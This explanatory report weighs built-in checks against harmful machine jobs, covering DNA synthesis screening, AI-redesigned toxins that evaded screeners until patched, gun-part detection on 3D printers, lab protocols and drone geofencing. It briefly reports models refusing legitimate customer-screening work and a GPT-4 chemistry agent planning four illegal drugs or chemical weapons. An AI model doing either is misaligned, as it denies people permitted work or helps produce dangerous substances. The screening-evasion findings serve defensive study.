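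The speech objection is stronger against the gun-file restrictions that New York passed alongside its printer law. EFF's *Stop New York's Attack on 3D Printing* (2026) warned that the original proposal could have exposed journalists and researchers to felony charges for sharing files. The final version reduced the offense to a misdemeanor and added an exception for people who reasonably believe the recipient will not print the parts illegally. EFF says it is unclear whether the exception also protects someone who possesses a file and intends to share it. These restrictions apply to people rather than machines, so controlling people instead of equipment does not always protect civil liberties.

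In a 2025 case on gun kits, the Supreme Court held that federal gun law can cover unfinished weapons when their intended function is clear. As Barros Farrar notes, the court did not address whether design files are more like speech or more like gun parts. No court appears to have ruled yet on a requirement that equipment block harmful use.

### Objections that would survive a perfect check

Suppose a check recognized every gun part, dangerous sequence or restricted area without error. That would answer complaints about blocked toys and film props, but most of the other objections would remain:

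| Objection | With perfect recognition | What else might answer it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owners can remove the check | Remains | Resistance to tampering |
| Companies can collect users' files | Remains | Checking files on the machine or in encrypted form |
| Manufacturers can lock in customers | Remains | A standard that any software can meet |
| The check can spread to other targets | Remains and may get worse | Legal limits on what it may block |
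| Authorized users need a second permission | Remains | Automatic recognition of licenses and flight approvals |
| The law violates gun rights | Remains | Exemptions for people who may lawfully make guns |

Better accuracy could make it more tempting to block other things, since software that recognizes any gun part would probably also be good at recognizing a branded toy or a tractor part. Technical improvements can't answer the belief that owners should control their machines. People who hold it might still accept a check on a machine that could start a pandemic, but they would be judging how much harm justifies the intrusion.

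Perfect recognition would also be much more useful for printers than for DNA synthesizers. Where unlicensed gun printing is illegal, identifying the part is usually enough to decide whether to block it, but with DNA, someone would still have to check who is requesting it.

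## Can a machine tell a harmful job from a harmless one?

No published check recognizes every hazard, but some do very well on narrow tasks. The two most important measures are the hit rate, which is the share of harmful jobs that a check flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless jobs that it flags. A single accuracy figure can mislead because harmful jobs are rare. If one job in 10,000 is harmful, a check that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate.

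When DNA screening flags an order, the order usually goes to a person, so a false alarm often leads to a review rather than a blocked order.

### Matching DNA by similarity

Similarity screening cuts a DNA order into short stretches, called windows, and searches a large database for each window's closest match. Most tools compare proteins as well as DNA. Each group of three DNA letters in a gene specifies one amino acid in a protein, but several groups can specify the same amino acid, so different DNA sequences can specify the same protein. Under the "best match" rule in the 2010 US guidance, the software flags a window if its closest match comes from a regulated pathogen or toxin.

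The 2023 guidance makes an exception for sequences that also occur in unregulated organisms. Dangerous bacteria share many genes with harmless ones, since both need the same basic machinery to live. Without the exception, the software would flag many harmless sequences.

In *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025) compared six screening tools on 999 fragments, each 200 letters long. Half came from regulated bacteria and viruses, and half from organisms not known to cause disease. Every tool caught at least 95% of the hazardous fragments and classified at least 97% of the whole set correctly. Judging by the published counts, the average tool missed about 1.5% of the hazardous fragments and wrongly flagged about 1% of the harmless ones. A majority vote of the six tools classified every fragment correctly.

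Many of the errors were disagreements about what counts as dangerous. One tool passed a fragment from a dangerous bacterium because it classed the gene as one for basic cell functions, while the database NIST used listed the gene as helping to cause disease. About half of the false alarms involved a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli* that has dangerous relatives. Better software cannot settle cases like these without a more exact definition of what counts as dangerous.

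The test was also deliberately easy. NIST wanted examples on which everyone should agree, so it chose hazardous fragments that it had found only in regulated organisms. The results are good evidence that the leading tools can do the basic job, but weaker evidence about unusual orders or suppliers that use other tools.

In *ADAPT*, a proposal for a research program on screening, Palya and Nelson (2026) consider the recognition of known viruses largely solved, except in very short pieces. Dangerous genes from bacteria, fungi, plants and animals are harder to recognize, mostly because biologists have not documented what many of them do.

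Short pieces are a problem because they contain less information and match harmless sequences by chance more often. Gemler, Flyangolts and colleagues (2026) report in *A perspective and demonstration of an approach to screening synthetic nucleic acid* that moving from 200 letters to 50 raised the flag rate by about 2%. A single large order can contain more than 600,000 short pieces, so this increase could mean tens of thousands of extra flags on a product that sells for a fraction of a cent per letter.

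Gemler and colleagues would therefore judge the order as a whole. If an order contains 1,000 pieces that match the virus that causes Covid-19, and all of them come from one gene, the customer is probably studying mutations in that gene. The order deserves much more attention if the pieces together cover nearly the whole genome. UltraQUICK, one of two tools they demonstrated for this purpose, missed 2.0% of the hazardous fragments in the NIST set and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the harmless ones. But those rates are for single fragments, and the researchers have not yet decided how much genome coverage should trigger a flag.

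### Exact matching of short stretches

A benchtop synthesizer has no expert standing next to it to resolve doubtful matches. SecureDNA, the screening service that some of these machines use, tries to avoid producing them. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2026), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, explain how its developers build the list of forbidden windows:

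1. They cut each controlled sequence into overlapping windows of 30 or 42 letters, and cut its proteins into windows of 20 amino acids.
2. For some windows they add variants, which are slightly altered versions that a model predicts would still work.
3. They delete every window that also appears in a known harmless sequence.

The list contains the controlled windows and their variants, minus any windows also found in harmless sequences. The system then checks the order for windows that exactly match one on the list, so there is no similarity score for a person to interpret.

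The developers tested the system on more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces of DNA that suppliers in the United States, Europe and China had already made. It would have refused roughly 400 of them, or 0.27%. Thirty of those refusals were false alarms, about one in 5,000 orders. All 30 involved viral sequences missing from the public database the developers had used to define harmless DNA. The system missed none of the controlled sequences that the developers identified in the orders.

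The false-alarm rate is impressive, but partly because the developers had already deleted every window that appears in known harmless DNA, so that DNA could hardly set off an alarm. The hit rate is less informative, because the test used past orders from real customers, which probably included few attempts to hide anything.

A bigger limitation is that even a machine that refused every controlled sequence would be turning away almost only legitimate researchers. Most of the 400 refusals were correct in that the sequence was on the controlled list, but almost all the customers were presumably legitimate. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a large DNA supplier, said that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*.

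SecureDNA uses exemption tokens, which are digital permits that a biosafety officer signs for a particular researcher or laboratory. When a customer presents a token, the system ignores matches to the sequences it covers. The sequence check finds the rare orders that need permission, and the token shows whether the customer has it.

### Proteins redesigned by AI

Similarity screening and exact matching both start from known hazards. AI design tools can produce a protein whose sequence differs a lot from the original but which may fold into the same shape and do the same thing. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, October 2025) reports the main test of how well screening detects such proteins. The researchers used openly available design software to create variants of harmful proteins and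 ran the corresponding DNA sequences through screening tools.

Microsoft led the study. The other participants included two DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, and several organizations that develop screening tools, among them Aclid, Battelle, RTX BBN Technologies and IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit in Geneva. Their involvement gave the team access to commercial tools and a quick way to fix them. Some of these companies had an interest in the result, although they published a serious weakness in their own products.

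The team generated about 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins. The four screening tools flagged nearly all the originals but were much less reliable on the redesigned versions. Several developers then updated their software. Palya and Nelson give these figures for three of the tools, counting only the designs that computer models rated as more likely to work:

| Screening tool | Flagged before the update | Flagged after the update |
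| --- | --- | --- |
| The weakest at the start | 31% | 99% |
| Two others | More than 80% | 97–98% |

*Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a preprint by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, put the average across all the tools at 97% after the updates. News reports gave other numbers. *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) put it at 72%. The lower figure probably covers all the designs, including many that were unlikely to work. The 97% figure is more relevant to safety because a toxin that doesn't work poses little threat.

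But nobody knows which designs would have worked, because the team made none of the proteins. Making thousands of possible toxins to test them would have been dangerous, so Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) redesigned harmless proteins instead in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*. New versions with the right predicted shape did not necessarily keep their activity. They concluded that the design tools of the time could not reliably rewrite a protein so that it both worked and escaped detection.

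So the original weakness was probably less dangerous than the 31% figure suggests, and 97% is not a measured hit rate for working toxins. The true rate could be higher or lower, depending on which designs work.

A follow-up tested shorter pieces of DNA. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, took 5,505 hazardous sequences, nearly all of them AI redesigns, and 1,036 harmless ones, and cut them into about 870,000 fragments. They scored each tool with Matthews correlation coefficient, which takes both kinds of error into account:

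MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and TN are the numbers of hazardous and harmless sequences the tool classified correctly, FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of misses. A perfect tool scores 1 and guessing scores about 0. If a test has equal numbers of hazardous and harmless sequences, a tool that classifies about 90% of each correctly scores about 0.8, and one that classifies about 75% of each correctly scores about 0.5.

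Two of the four tools did about as well on fragments as on whole sequences, down to around 50 letters, the minimum length for which the new US policy requires screening. Of the other two, one missed too many hazards and the other raised too many false alarms, but alternative versions of both did better. At 50 letters, the tools' scores ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8.

This is encouraging, but the test used only AI designs that at least three of the four tools had already flagged at full length. The results therefore show how well the tools can still detect those designs in short pieces, not what share of all AI designs they would catch.

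Wittmann and colleagues expect the current methods to fail if design tools learn to make working proteins that barely resemble natural ones. In July 2026 they thought existing tools largely couldn't do this. That judgment could go out of date quickly.

The 2026 study identifies the tools only by number, and researchers have to request the underlying data. Monrad and colleagues include similar secrecy among their goals for 2030, so that an attacker cannot easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. Withholding the names is sensible, but it means that suppliers cannot use the study to find the best screening tool.

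Good software also doesn't guarantee that a supplier will stop a dangerous order. In an earlier exercise that Baum and colleagues cite, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped DNA from the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. Judging by that exercise, Monrad and colleagues set a demanding target: they want 90% of suppliers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests by 2030.

### Predicting what a protein does

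The longer-term alternative is to predict what a protein does, regardless of what it resembles. Much of this work uses protein language models, which learn patterns from large collections of protein sequences, similar to how chatbots learn from text. These models convert each protein into a list of numbers called an embedding. Proteins with similar functions often have similar embeddings even when their sequences differ, and a simple classifier can learn to tell one group from another.

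*Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) tests this idea on viral proteins. The researchers trained a classifier with one family of viruses left out, tested it on that family, and repeated the process for 13 families. The median score was 0.984. This score is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen viral protein above a randomly chosen non-viral one, and guessing would score 0.5. The result shows that a model can recognize something about viruses it was not trained to find. But many viral proteins are harmless on their own, and a screen has to find the dangerous ones.

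Abel and colleagues propose starting with specialist models that each rule out one harmful function, rather than work out everything a protein does. One such function is disabling the cell's machinery for making proteins, as a certain group of toxins does. If a model could not rule out its function with confidence, a person would review the order. Toxins would come first because biologists understand many of them well, followed by the proteins that viruses use to enter cells. Proteins that interfere with the immune system would come later, since their effects depend more on context.

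Using many specialist models could produce too many false alarms. If 100 models each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless orders, and their errors were independent, together they would flag about 63% of harmless orders. Palya and Nelson suggest running fast, simple checks on every sequence and using the models that need more computing power only when the result remains unclear. They estimate that a five-year program to develop such tools would cost $65 million to $80 million. No screening tool based on predicted function was ready for routine use as of July 2026, according to Wittmann and colleagues.

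Language models that read a written description of the protein might offer a shortcut. *CRC-Screen* combines sequence similarity with the judgments of five general-purpose language models and a measure of how closely the description resembles those of known toxins. Its developer tested it on 200 toxins and 400 harmless proteins. In each of ten rounds, the developer held back the toxins from one group of animals, such as pit vipers, and then tested the system on them. Across the ten rounds, the system caught every toxin and raised one false alarm. Sequence similarity alone, when set to catch nearly all the toxins, flagged every harmless protein.

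These results are weaker than they look. The similarity measure was deliberately basic, so its failure is weak evidence about commercial tools. The descriptions came from a curated public database, and the developer used a keyword from the same database to define which proteins were toxins, so the answer may have been easy to find. Real orders may arrive with a poor description or none. The method also has a mathematically guaranteed upper limit on its expected miss rate, but for unfamiliar groups that limit was between 24% and 49%, far above the zero misses in the test.

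### Gun parts and 3D printers

A printer check has to recognize a shape, which digital fingerprints of files cannot do. Geometric matching calculates features of the object itself. The vibration method that Columbia tested is useful because a part can lie in any direction on the print bed, and its natural frequencies stay the same when it is turned or moved. The software then measures how close those features are to the features of known gun parts, and someone has to choose how close they must be to count as a match.

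Trained classifiers need many examples, and early researchers had few. To address this shortage, *C3PO* and *Image Dataset for Visual Objects Classification in 3D Printing* (2018) presented collections of images for training software to spot weapons before or during printing. Both are now mainly of historical interest.

Columbia's benchmark is more useful, but its strong results come from 28 designs of a single automatic-fire device. Even if a check caught all 28 and the designs were unrelated, its true miss rate could be as high as about 10% at 95% confidence. Several designs probably share features, which weakens the evidence further.

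By the same arithmetic, it would be hard to verify that a check meets the standard Columbia suggests. To show that the check misses fewer than one harmful file in 1,000, a tester would have to run it on about 3,000 independent harmful designs without a miss. To show fewer than one false refusal in 10,000, the tester would have to run it on about 30,000 harmless files without an error. Harmless files are easy to find, but there may not be enough gun designs, since the 2023 survey that Everytown cites found just over 1,000 online. Testers could create variations on known designs, but a check that recognizes many versions of one part may still fail on a new one.

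The device in Columbia's test is also a favorable case because it has a distinctive shape and few lawful uses. Other gun parts are harder to identify by shape. A barrel is basically a tube, and many small parts look like ordinary pins, springs or brackets. A film prop may look very much like a real gun on the outside but be unable to fire. A check that examines one file at a time would work best on parts that are essential to the gun and unlike anything else people print.

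Everytown and the shape-search company Physna are optimistic that these checks can work in practice, while the head of the Association of 3D Printing and the professionals cited by the NRA's lobbying arm are not.

None of these statements measures how often a check would be right. Shape-search software already finds similar parts, but that does not show how often it would raise false alarms on the things hobbyists print. The critics' most concrete number is EFF's count of the printer instructions for a simple part. That count supports the claim that a cheap printer would struggle to do the analysis itself, but it does not show that software with access to the full model would fail to recognize a gun part.

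Columbia's results support a position between the two sides. They suggest that a check can work for a known, distinctive part when it has the whole 3D model, contrary to the claim that "it cannot work." But "the technology exists" is an overstatement if it means a check for every part that New York's law covers, at an error rate people would tolerate.

### Laboratory protocols

Most steps in a dangerous experiment also appear in harmless ones. A robot moves liquid, heats it, shakes it and waits. It usually cannot independently tell what a container holds, so the check relies on the labels the user entered.

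Software can check a protocol at several levels. The simplest checks, like PUDA's, confirm that each command is valid and within the machine's limits. A more informative check compares the named materials with lists of controlled chemicals and pathogens, much as DNA screening compares sequences. This can catch materials that are dangerous in themselves, but not ordinary ingredients that become dangerous in combination. To catch those, software has to work out what the whole protocol would produce, and general AI models are the obvious candidates for that.

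In an early test, described in *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models*, Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes (2023) asked a chemistry agent built on GPT-4 to make 11 illegal drugs and chemical weapons. The agent went ahead with a plan for four. It refused the other seven, but in most cases it recognized the danger only after looking up the substance on the internet. Eleven requests are too few for a reliable rate, and the model is now very old, but the agent's frequent need to look substances up is still informative.

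Zhou and colleagues' *LabSafety Bench*, first released in 2024, tests whether AI models can recognize dangers to people working in the laboratory. In a later version that covered 19 models, none scored above 70% at identifying hazards. Newer models would probably do better. But the benchmark is about accidents such as fires and toxic fumes, so a model could be excellent at identifying fire risks and still fail to recognize that a safe procedure makes something harmful.

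A model may also recognize a hazard and continue anyway, or refuse legitimate work because the subject sounds dangerous. Several models refused in this way when Acelas and colleagues asked them to help with customer screening. A useful test would include both hazardous protocols and harmless ones that share the same vocabulary, and would report the error rate for each separately.

The published systems closest to a real check on laboratory work have had only limited tests. LabGuard has run only in simulation. *PEN-STACK* screens a genome design before any protocol leaves the system, and its verdicts on eight designs matched expert labels. But its developers did not run an established DNA screening tool on the same designs for comparison.

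More capable models should get better at working out what a protocol makes, but knowing the product is not enough to determine whether a particular customer should be making it.

### Drones

Location is the easiest thing for any of these machines to check. A drone's satellite receiver usually gives its position to within a few meters, and the software only has to calculate whether that point lies inside a boundary on a map. Many of the practical errors arose because DJI's zones did not always match the FAA's, or because some pilots had official permission that DJI had not yet processed.

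The purpose of a job is much harder to detect. A flight along a power line could be a routine inspection or preparation for sabotage, and the route, height and speed could be the same in both cases. A check could look for unusual patterns, such as repeated flights near a prison at night. Such a pattern might give the authorities a reason to look more closely, but the drone might equally belong to the prison's own security staff.

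AI perception gives the check more facts about the drone's surroundings. With a camera and a trained model, a drone could recognize people or vehicles and refuse to fly low over a crowd, even where the map shows no restriction. It could also estimate from motor effort whether it was carrying extra weight. These features would improve safety because many accidents depend only on physical conditions. They are less helpful against deliberate misuse, because a harmless flight can produce the same readings as a harmful one. A photographer may have permission to film the crowd, and the extra weight may be medicine.

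Using a camera to detect people also introduces errors that a map check does not have. Recognizing people from the air gets harder in the dark, in rain and at greater heights. Blocking every flight when detection is uncertain would ground many harmless flights, but allowing them all would let some go ahead over the crowds the rule was supposed to protect.

### What makes a harm recognizable

The checks that work best look for a short list of things that are rare in ordinary work and unlike anything else. Banknotes are the clearest example. Known dangerous viruses come close, since most contain thousands of short stretches that occur nowhere else, according to Baum and colleagues, and few customers order them. The harder cases lack at least one of these advantages:

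| Job | Is there a good list of hazards? | Do harmless jobs look the same? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Making DNA from a known dangerous virus | Yes | Seldom, and mainly in specialist research |
| Making an AI-redesigned toxin | Only of the originals | Unclear, because few designs have had laboratory tests |
| Printing a known, distinctive gun part | Yes, though it needs constant updates | Seldom, apart from props and replicas |
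| Printing a simple gun part | Yes, but the shapes are ordinary | Often |
| Running a hazardous protocol | Only of some materials | Often |
| Flying into a restricted area | Yes, a map | Only when the pilot has permission |
| Flying with harmful intent | No | Nearly always |

Better AI should help most where the hazard is in the file but hard to detect, as with a redesigned toxin or a modified gun part. It will help much less where the same job could be harmless or harmful depending on who requests it, because the check then needs information about the person that even a stronger model cannot work out from the job alone.

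The law can make some of these cases easier. If a state bans unlicensed gun printing, a printer only has to check whether the part is a receiver and whether the person has a license, not why they want it. Permits for dangerous viruses can simplify checks on DNA synthesis in the same way. This works when lawful users are few enough to license, which is true of people who work with smallpox genes but not of people who fly drones near power lines or use a laboratory robot to grow cells.

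## Should the check run on the machine or somewhere else?

A machine can examine a sequence, a shape or a position by itself, but it usually needs outside help to confirm that a user has a license or that its list of hazards is up to date. Designers can divide this work in three ways:

- In a local check, the machine stores the list and judges each job itself.
- In a remote check, the user sends the job to a service, which judges it and sends the machine its instructions.
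- In a split check, a service approves the job, and the machine confirms that the approval is genuine and covers the job it is about to run.

The certificate system that IFP found on some benchtop synthesizers is a split check.

| Test | Local check | Remote check | Split check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidentiality of the user's work | Strong, since nothing leaves the machine | Weak, since the service reads every job | Strong if the job leaves only in encoded form |
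| Secrecy of the hazard list | Weak, since every machine carries a copy | Strong | Strong if the list stays with the service |
| Freshness of the list | As good as the last update | Always current | Current at the time of approval |
| Work without a network | Yes | No | Only with approvals obtained in advance |
| Delay | Depends on the machine's processor | Depends on the connection and the server | Usually seconds |
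| Patterns across many jobs | Only on that machine | Across all the service's users | Across all users, but in less detail |
| Who holds the record | The user | The service | The service or a regulator |
| When the service is down | Keeps working with an aging list | Stops | Stops, apart from jobs approved in advance |

For a DNA synthesizer, confidentiality and the secrecy of the list are the hardest to combine.

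### Two secrets in DNA screening

A company's DNA sequences can be valuable trade secrets. Running the check on the machine would keep them private, but anyone who owned a machine would also have a copy of the hazard list. A remote check would avoid that, but the company would have to send its sequences to whoever runs the check.

People disagree about how much secrecy the list needs. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) reports that SecureDNA's developers said keeping the list secret was not very important, since public documents already describe most known hazards. They said secrecy mattered more for the few newly discovered hazards that are not yet widely known. Sherman and colleagues still considered secrecy an important goal, partly because the list also contains altered versions of known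 hazards, but added that much simpler designs would be possible without it.

The developers' argument is persuasive for viruses on published control lists. The biosecurity nonprofit IBBIS lets anyone download its screening tool, commec, and run it offline. Secrecy is more useful when a scientist has just noticed an unannounced threat. Baum and colleagues want that scientist to be able to add the threat to the list without drawing attention to it.

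### How SecureDNA screens a sequence without reading it

SecureDNA compares short windows of a sequence with a list of hazardous ones, and tries to protect both secrets. Sending the service only a fingerprint of each window, a number computed from its letters, would hide very little. The windows are short, so anyone who held the fingerprints could compute the fingerprints of many likely sequences and look for matches.

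SecureDNA therefore mixes a secret key into each fingerprint. If the machine or the database held the key, either could use it to decode the other's data, so the key belongs to separate key servers. A query works like this:

1. The machine turns each window of the sequence into a fingerprint.
2. It scrambles the fingerprint with a random number that it keeps to itself, and sends the result to the key servers.
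3. The key servers apply the secret key to the scrambled number and send it back.
4. The machine removes its own scrambling, which leaves the fingerprint with only the key applied.
5. The machine sends this keyed fingerprint to the database, which holds the keyed fingerprints of hazardous windows and looks for a match.
6. The database answers "accepted", "alert" or "denied", with a signed and dated statement of which version of the list it used.

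The machine can remove its scrambling in step 4 even after the servers have applied a key it doesn't know, as a small example shows. Suppose all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 23, the fingerprint is 2, the machine's random number is 3 and the secret key is 7. The machine computes 2³ = 8 and sends it to the key server. The server computes 8⁷, which leaves a remainder of 12, and sends that back. In this example, raising a number to the 4th power undoes raising it to the 3rd, so the machine computes 12⁴ and gets 13, which is the remainder of 2⁷, the fingerprint with only the key applied.

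The key applied directly to the fingerprint gives the same answer, because 2⁷ = 128 also leaves a remainder of 13. The machine now has the keyed fingerprint without having received the key. The key server received only the number 8, which reveals nothing, since any other fingerprint could have become 8 with a different random number. In general, if M is the fingerprint, r the random number and k the key, then

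((Mʳ)ᵏ)^(1/r) = Mᵏ

where 1/r stands for the power that undoes r. The real system works with far larger numbers, so nobody could find the key by trying every possibility.

Several servers each hold a share of the key, and none holds the whole key. In Baum and colleagues' example, any three of five servers can apply the key together, so the system keeps working with two offline. Fewer than three shares reveal nothing about the key. The servers also replace their shares regularly, which makes old stolen shares useless.

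Whoever runs the database can still tell roughly how long an order is, and possibly whether different customers' orders have parts in common. If there is a match, they can also tell which group of entries the order matched. The user can't browse the list but learns something from a denial. In the 2024 version, every entry came from a publicly known hazard, and the software showed the user which part of the sequence had matched which hazard. The key servers limit how many queries a user can make, so that nobody can reconstruct the list by testing one sequence after another.

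Sherman and colleagues found some security weaknesses in version 1.0.8 of the software, and version 1.1.0 fixed the main one.

### Speed, cost and updates

SecureDNA is free to use, and a typical query in the 2024 tests was faster than loading most web pages. The machine's part of the check can run on a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer that cost about $50 at the time. The Pi processed more than 100 bases per second, so a 120-base strand would take about a second and a 5,000-base gene less than a minute. Making the DNA takes hours, so the delay hardly matters.

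The service is also cheap to run. For about $8,000 a year, the prototype's servers could screen 10 billion bases, or about 80 cents per million bases. Baum and colleagues estimated that a one-time $50,000 hardware purchase would be enough to screen all the DNA made worldwide over the following five years. These are the developers' own estimates and seem to cover only computing, so paying staff to maintain the list would cost extra.

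A central list is easy to keep current. SecureDNA updates its list daily. When a credible new threat appears, the staff first add every 30-letter window from it, without removing those that also occur in harmless DNA. This gives immediate protection but causes some extra false alarms until the staff replace these temporary entries with fully processed ones. A local list could get the same updates, but only when its machine connected.

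### Turning a verdict into permission

A mail-order DNA supplier can treat SecureDNA's screening result as advice and ask a person to look at the order. The result is final on a benchtop synthesizer, so the check only works if the machine cannot run without an approval. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that software alone cannot guarantee this.

*Towards Hardware-Governed Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (Srimokla and Petrie, 2026) proposes enforcing approval on the machine by adding a separate processor that controls whether a run can start. For each job, the processor would first obtain a signed record that the sequence had passed screening. The record would contain the sequence only in encoded form. The processor would then send the record to a regulator, along with the machine's identity and a new random number that ties the approval to that one request.

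The regulator would check the record and return a digital signature. Before signing, it could ask for proof of the user's identity or estimate the machine's location from how quickly it answers a signal. Just before synthesis, the processor would encode the sequence again and stop the run if it didn't match the approved one.

The processor could send encoded windows to an outside service such as SecureDNA for screening, or it could screen locally by running an approved tool with its own signed copy of the list. A split check therefore does not always keep the list secret, because the list may be stored locally even when approval comes from outside.

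This design is preliminary and assumes that a regulator would be available to sign every job at any hour. But US rules have moved toward it. The 2024 framework required built-in screening to work "in a verifiable manner" and preferably use regularly updated databases, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and a local check could have met that requirement. The November 2026 policy, as NTI describes it, requires a verified screener to authorize each job. That sounds more like a split check, although the policy doesn't clearly exclude a screener that runs on the machine.

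### Working offline

Many laboratories run their synthesizers without a continuous network connection. In Srimokla and Petrie's design, such a machine would store a few approvals in advance, each for one sequence and with a strict expiry time. Without a valid approval, it would not run. A longer expiry time is more convenient for the laboratory but keeps a stolen machine usable for longer.

IFP argued in 2024 that cryptography could allow central screening even for air-gapped machines, which have no network connection. In principle, a user could carry the encoded request on a memory stick to an internet-connected computer and bring the signed approval back. This would be tedious for a laboratory that designs new sequences every day but bearable for one that makes a few a week.

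An outage at the service is more serious because it affects every machine at once. Dividing the key among several servers helps, and Baum and colleagues also suggest keeping copies of the database on several servers. Permanent closure would be harder to deal with. SecureDNA has depended on philanthropic funding, while a laboratory may keep a synthesizer for ten years or more. Most of the software is open source, so another organization could take over the service, but it would also need the hazard list or a way to build a new one. A government that requires machines to use a service should probably arrange for a successor in advance.

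### Records and patterns across jobs

A local check can use only one machine's history. A service can compare jobs from many machines, which helps when no single job looks suspicious. The open letter published by GEN makes this argument for mandatory recordkeeping and adds that people are less likely to misuse DNA if they know someone could trace it.

Privacy limits what a service can compare. SecureDNA can count how many hazards each machine's queries match and look for unusual patterns. But it cannot read the rest of an order, and whenever the secret key changes, the same sequence produces a different fingerprint. Baum and colleagues suggest storing the fingerprints and dividing each old key among trusted parties, who would release it only after a catastrophe. Investigators could then test past orders against a hazard nobody had recognized at the time. This would protect ordinary users'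 secrets well and help find a culprit, but it would do little to stop the attack, except by deterrence.

The new US policy requires screening records to be kept for eight years, and a laboratory might sell or scrap a synthesizer before then, so the machine is a poor place for the only copy. In Srimokla and Petrie's design, the regulator would automatically have a signed, encoded record of every approved sequence. That is probably the best arrangement for investigators, though some companies may dislike giving a government even an encoded record of everything they make.

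### Three designs for 3D printers

The June 2026 draft of California's printer bill named three places to put the check. The California Senate Judiciary Committee describes the first two in some detail:

| Design | Where the check runs | What the check examines | What the printer accepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firmware | On the printer | G-code | Files from any program |
| Integrated pre-print software | Usually on the user's computer | The 3D model | Files from one approved program |
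| Handshake authentication | Left undefined, presumably in outside software | Left undefined | Presumably files from any approved program |

The firmware design is a local check. It examines every file that reaches the printer, and users can keep their favorite slicer. But 3D Printing Industry, a trade news site, shares EFF's doubt that many consumer printers have enough computing power to examine the files. Sending them to a server instead would make this a remote check.

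The pre-print design moves the check to the slicer, which usually runs on a laptop or desktop computer far more powerful than a printer's control board. The slicer approves the file and the printer only confirms where it came from, so this is a kind of split check with both halves in the user's home. Files don't have to leave the building, and the printer can work offline between updates. The drawback is that users are locked into one slicer, which EFF objects to.

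The draft used the term "handshake authentication" without defining it. In computing, a handshake is an exchange in which two devices or programs establish how they will communicate, often by proving their identities. With a handshake, a printer could accept files from several outside programs, as long as each proved it was approved.

The draft grouped handshakes with designs meant to be compatible with open-source software, but handshakes are hard to combine with open-source slicers. Anyone can change such a slicer, so the printer would need evidence that the copy on the user's computer still contained the check. Alternatively, a separate approved program could examine the finished G-code from any slicer and sign it. The program would still have to reconstruct the shape, but it would run on a computer with enough power to do so.

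A printer's hazard list is less sensitive than a DNA list. To recognize a gun part, the software may need only measurements of its shape, which are much less useful to a gunmaker than the design file. The list can therefore be stored on the user's computer, which removes one of the main reasons for a remote check. Frequent updates would still need a connection, and a printer in a school workshop might go months without one. Adafruit, which sells electronics to hobbyists, has warned that cloud verification could harm education and offline printing, according to 3D Printing Industry.

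For cheap printers, a check on the user's computer looks like the most practical of these options, as long as manufacturers support more than one slicer. This assessment doesn't cover how well the check would resist an owner determined to bypass it.

### Drones and cloud laboratories

A drone needs a local check more than the other machines do because it can lose its connection in flight and has no time to wait for an answer at a boundary. A map of restricted areas is also easy to keep on the drone, since their locations are mostly public and checking the drone's position against them takes very little computing.

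A drone's map is hard to keep current. An authority may close the airspace over a wildfire at short notice, and a drone with last month's map wouldn't warn the pilot. EU rules therefore require drones with geo-awareness to have a way to load and update the map. The drone must also warn the pilot when its positioning is too poor for geo-awareness to work, but it doesn't have to land, so it can keep flying without the check.

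DJI's old no-fly system kept its map on the drone but granted permission remotely. A pilot approved to enter a restricted zone could load a time-limited permit onto the drone before leaving for the site. These permits were much like the stored approvals for offline synthesizers.

In a cloud laboratory, customers use machines that the operator owns. The operator already has the full protocol, so hiding it from the operator's own check would achieve nothing, and the hazard list can stay on the operator's servers. Customers already need a network to submit jobs, so a check that depends on one adds little inconvenience, and experiments that have already passed can continue during an outage.

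The operator could still use an outside service for part of the check, such as SecureDNA to screen the DNA sequences in a protocol, without showing its customers' designs to another company. The operator has a record of everything a customer has run in its laboratory, but not of what that customer has run elsewhere.

An operator may order DNA on a customer's behalf. In its guide to the 2024 framework, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told suppliers to ask whether the buyer of a sequence of concern was the end user and, if not, to assess the end user as well.

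### What machines can run by themselves

The Raspberry Pi in SecureDNA's 2024 test did only the machine's side of each query, while the hazard list stayed on a server. That server was also modest, with 15 gigabytes of memory and an ordinary disk. Noon and Oualline, of Yale University, count both SecureDNA and commec among the platforms that have shown screening to be feasible for benchtop synthesizers. Commec's full search uses public sequence databases that take up hundreds of gigabytes, but a drive that size costs little compared with a $292,000 synthesizer. So even in 2024, computing power was probably not the main obstacle to local DNA screening, and keeping the hazard list secret and current was harder.

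Hardware for running AI models locally has improved. In December 2024 Nvidia halved the price of the Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras, to $249. It can run compressed language models with several billion parameters, which are much weaker than the leading models but could compare a protocol with a written description of an approved project. A synthesizer or laboratory robot could easily include a more powerful computer. Srimokla and Petrie suggest that a synthesizer could run new classifiers in an advisory mode, where the classifiers report results but cannot block jobs, until their false-alarm rates are acceptable.

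The same $249 computer would double the price of an entry-level printer. More expensive printers have had some capacity to run AI for years. Bambu Lab's X1 Carbon, released in 2022, included a small AI processor to help detect failed prints. A firmware check is therefore more realistic on new models than EFF's description of existing printers suggests. However, nobody seems to have published a test of gun-part detection running on a consumer printer's own processor.

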